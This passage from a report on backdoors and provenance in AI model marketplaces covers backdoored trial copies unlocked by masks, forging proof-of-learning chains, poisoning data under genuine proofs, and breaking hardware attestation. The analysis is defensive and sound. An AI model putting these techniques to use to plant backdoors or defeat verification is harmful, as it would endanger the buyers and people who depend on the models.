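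Suppose a buyer tests a model on 300 ordinary pictures and requires at least 250 correct answers. By the formula for P(pass), the backdoored model passes about 91% of the time and the clean one about 84%. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the buyer is at least as likely to accept the dangerous model as the safe one. The secret prompts in *LLM eBay* would be no better at detecting the backdoor, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not check for backdoors or provenance.

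### A backdoor as a lock on the trial copy

Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor to protect the seller. In their proposed sale, the buyer pays a deposit and tests a trial copy that contains the backdoor. If the buyer pays the rest, the seller supplies "masks", tables of numbers that multiply the outputs of the network's inner layers and cancel the trigger's effect. If the buyer keeps using the trial copy without paying the rest, the seller publishes the trigger, and anyone can then make the model fail.

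The seller trains the network, the trigger and the masks together so that the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly with or without the masks, but triggered pictures correctly only with them. A penalty keeps most mask values close to 1, so that the masks change little else.

| Pictures | Clean model | Trial copy, ordinary | Trial copy, with trigger | With masks, ordinary | With masks and trigger |
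|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 85.88% | 0.57% | 85.90% | 84.77% |
| German traffic signs | 98.38% | 97.69% | 0.12% | 97.95% | 97.66% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 73.91% | 74.06% | 10.43% | 74.33% | 71.33% |

Buyers could not easily remove the lock. Fine-tuning on 5% of the original training data barely affected it. Retraining the network with a cleaned copy as a guide worked on traffic signs, but accuracy fell to 75%.

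The proposal is a lot to ask of an honest buyer, who has to install a model with a known backdoor and trust that the masks remove everything. A dishonest seller could plant a second backdoor that the masks leave in place. The masks also don't change the underlying weights, so anyone who copies those weights into a derived model without the masks could bring back the known backdoor.

The threat to publish the trigger works only if hostile outsiders can reach the model. It would worry a company that uses face recognition at its doors, but not a plant nursery that uses the model only on photos of its own leaves. In cases where the threat works, publishing the trigger would endanger the people who depend on the model as well as the buyer who didn't pay.

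A simpler way to protect the seller is to keep the model on the platform's server during the trial, so the buyer sends in pictures and sees only the answers. Schneider and Abraham (2025), in *AI Exchange Platforms*, found this kind of online testing on 8 of the 26 platforms they examined. However, the buyer has to share its test data with the platform, and a determined buyer could train a copy of the model on the answers.

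### What a signature and a bill of materials prove

Tests of a model's behaviour can miss backdoors, so a buyer may ask for evidence of how the seller made the model. There are several kinds of evidence, and each proves less than its name suggests.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved exactly these files | Whether the files are safe |
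| Bill of materials | The seller declared these components and sources | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Proof-of-learning | The seller has checkpoints that look like steps of a training run | Whether the run really happened, and whether the data was clean |
| Hardware attestation | A chip reported that it had loaded a particular program | Whether somebody has stolen the chip's key, and whether the data was clean |
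| Cryptographic proof of training | The stated steps, on the stated data, produced these weights | Whether the data was clean |

To sign a model, the publisher computes a checksum of each file and signs the list, so that any later change to a signed file makes the buyer's check fail. An attacker can hide instructions in the chat template and settings, so the signature has to cover them as well as the weights. Signing takes little effort, but it protects only against outsiders who swap files, not against a dishonest supplier.

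Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the base model's signature no longer matches the derived model. The reuser has to sign the new files and state the checksum of the old ones. If every reuser does this, a buyer can follow the signatures back to the original supplier, though each signature shows only which model the signer claimed to have started from.

A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, now have fields for AI models. The list is most useful after something goes wrong. If somebody finds a backdoor in a base model, a buyer can search its records and quickly see whether any of its models were built on that one. But a seller can leave the base model off the list, and then only a derivation test might reveal it. A seller who signed the list can't easily deny having made the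 false statement.

### Evidence that training took place

Proof-of-learning tries to show that a seller did the work of training. During training, the seller saves checkpoints of the weights and records which examples it used between them. A verifier picks a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the recorded training and checks that the result is close enough to the next checkpoint:

‖Wₜ₊₁ − repeated result‖ ≤ tolerance

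The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs can differ slightly on different hardware, but forgers can exploit it. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that build a plausible series of checkpoints without doing the training. A variant that compares checksums removes the tolerance, but it can reject an honest seller whose repeated run differs in the last decimal place. Both versions expose training data to the verifier, and checking a whole run takes nearly as much computation as training the model again.

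PoLO replaces the repeated training with a chain of watermarks. It divides training into stretches called shards, and each shard has to leave its own watermark in the weights:

watermark for shard x = F(hash of: weights after shard x − 1, x, a secret number from the verifier, the seller's identity)

The seller trains on its normal task with an added penalty for wrong watermark bits, and finishes the shard once enough bits are right. It then adds random noise to some of the other weights to make private data harder to recover, though this doesn't provide the guarantee of differential privacy. To check a shard, the verifier asks for the weights before and after it. It recomputes the watermark from the earlier weights, looks for it in the later ones, and measures accuracy on public test data. Changing one checkpoint changes every later watermark, so a forger can't simply replace a piece in the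 middle.

Verification took 1.5% to 10% of the computation that earlier methods needed, and the verifier never saw the training data. When a model changes owners, the parties can add a short fine-tuning shard that carries the new owner's identity and keeps the old chain. The seller has to trust the verifier, who receives complete copies of the weights.

Forging a chain cost 1.1 to 4 times as much as producing an honest one. Deng and colleagues count a forgery as a failure if it costs at least as much as honest training, because a rational thief would not attempt it. At 1.1 times the cost, however, a forger who pays 10% less for computing than the honest seller would spend slightly less than the seller. Deng and colleagues also assume a marketplace that refuses models without a valid watermark, and they exclude grey markets, theft by insiders and attackers who only want to do damage.

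Someone who wants to spread a backdoor can train honestly on poisoned data and receive a genuine proof. PoLO hides the data from the verifier to protect the seller's privacy, so the verifier can't see that the data is poisoned.

### Proofs that particular code ran on particular data

A cryptographic proof of training has no such tolerance for a forger to exploit. The seller first publishes a commitment to its dataset, like those that owners use for watermarks. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof for each training step, showing that the step was correct without disclosing the data or the weights.

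The time and memory required rule this out for most models. Deng and colleagues report that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 pictures. At that speed, the proofs alone for a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The computer also needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. The seller trains the model in a protected area of a processor, and the chip signs a report containing a checksum of the program it loaded. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The buyer then has to trust the chip instead of the seller, but an attacker can break into the chip. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors and forge attestations with them.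 The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest seller has when training on its own server.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would certify a model trained on poisoned data. But it would let an auditor inspect the dataset later and know that it is the one the seller used. The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because in the random-feature backdoor described earlier, the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data and tampered only with the random starting values. A buyer could guard against this by contributing to the random seed after the seller has committed to the data.

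### Who vouches for whom

All of this evidence depends on somebody the buyer already trusts, such as a publisher, an auditor or a chip maker. In what ETSI calls a chain of trust, trust starts at one root and passes from each party to the next. If the nursery trusts a seller because the seller trusts a base model's supplier, a compromised supplier harms them both. Most model reuse works this way, usually without any formal check between one party and the next.

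Decentralised trust, which has no single root, suits federated learning without a central server, where several participants check each other and the system may keep working after an attack on one of them. This protection depends on having several independent checkers, so it does little for a buyer whose model has only one supplier.

The audit records that ETSI recommends for joint projects are meant to stop participants from denying what they did (non-repudiation). If each of the three hospitals in the earlier example signed its update, the third could not deny having sent −0.30. A conventional certificate authority could certify the signing keys, or the participants could keep the records in a shared ledger that nobody can alter. In one design ETSI describes, a group of servers has to agree on each round's updates before adding them to a blockchain.

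Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed AI projects built on blockchains and concluded that a ledger's permanent record helps auditors but can't prevent poisoning without separate methods of detecting or outvoting bad contributions. More open records can also expose private information. In the hospital example, a ledger that stored the updates themselves would give every reader the material for the data-recovery attacks described earlier, so storing only signed checksums would be safer.

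### What standards and law require

ETSI's non-binding report on collaborative AI suggests topics for future standards, including trustworthy collaboration with auditing and non-repudiation. ETSI has since adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, with baseline security requirements for AI. Developers who follow it have to keep an audit trail and publish checksums for the model components they release. An organisation that adopts a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and add safeguards. It also has to repeat the evaluations of any released model it intends to use.

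These are sensible duties for a reuser, but few reusers currently meet them. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it mandatory, and it does not require proof of how a model was trained. In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued guidance that focuses on the data. It recommends tracking where data came from, using checksums to detect changes and signing trusted versions.

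The EU AI Act legally requires suppliers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document how they trained and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". A seller who charges for access loses that exemption, according to European Commission guidelines published in July 2025.

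Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually takes on a supplier's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

Ordinary fine-tuning is far below this limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the limit. An attacker can plant a backdoor with far fewer tokens, so the rule leaves out nearly all the modifications that matter here. Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, though the rule may be a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork.

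The Act addresses the problem more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine or hiring. Suppliers of these systems must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. The rules don't specify which measures to use, and no available scanner could guarantee that they worked. The nursery's leaf classifier is not a general-purpose model and is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, so none of these duties would protect it.

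The AI Act requires documents, not proof that training took place. US copyright law protects platforms that remove infringing material after a complaint, and does not make them check ownership before a sale. Deng and colleagues therefore overstate both laws when they argue that, in practice, the two require marketplaces to verify training effort and ownership together.

### What hubs have adopted

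Platforms have adopted very little of this. For their survey, last updated in August 2025, Schneider and Abraham signed up to platforms as ordinary users and read what the sites published. Of the 26 platforms, 17 gave no information on how suppliers had trained their models and 10 gave none on the data. Only two let buyers compare models by measured performance.

Sixteen platforms relied entirely on internal reviews, mostly under unpublished rules. Seven used customer reviews and three used academic peer review. Some medical models also had approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Peer review is weak evidence about a downloaded model, because referees judge the paper and rarely examine the file uploaded later. The survey may have missed checks that platforms do privately, and it gives a site with a dozen models the same weight as Hugging Face.

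Signing has made the most progress. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads but does not require it. Bills of materials are less advanced, since most models on Hugging Face do not even name the model they were built from.

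Proofs of training remain rare. Lui and colleagues' survey lists proof-of-learning as the safeguard for just one project, Gensyn, a network that pays people for the use of their computers. Gensyn uses the proof to check whether people did the work they were paid for, which is easier than checking whether the resulting model is safe to reuse.
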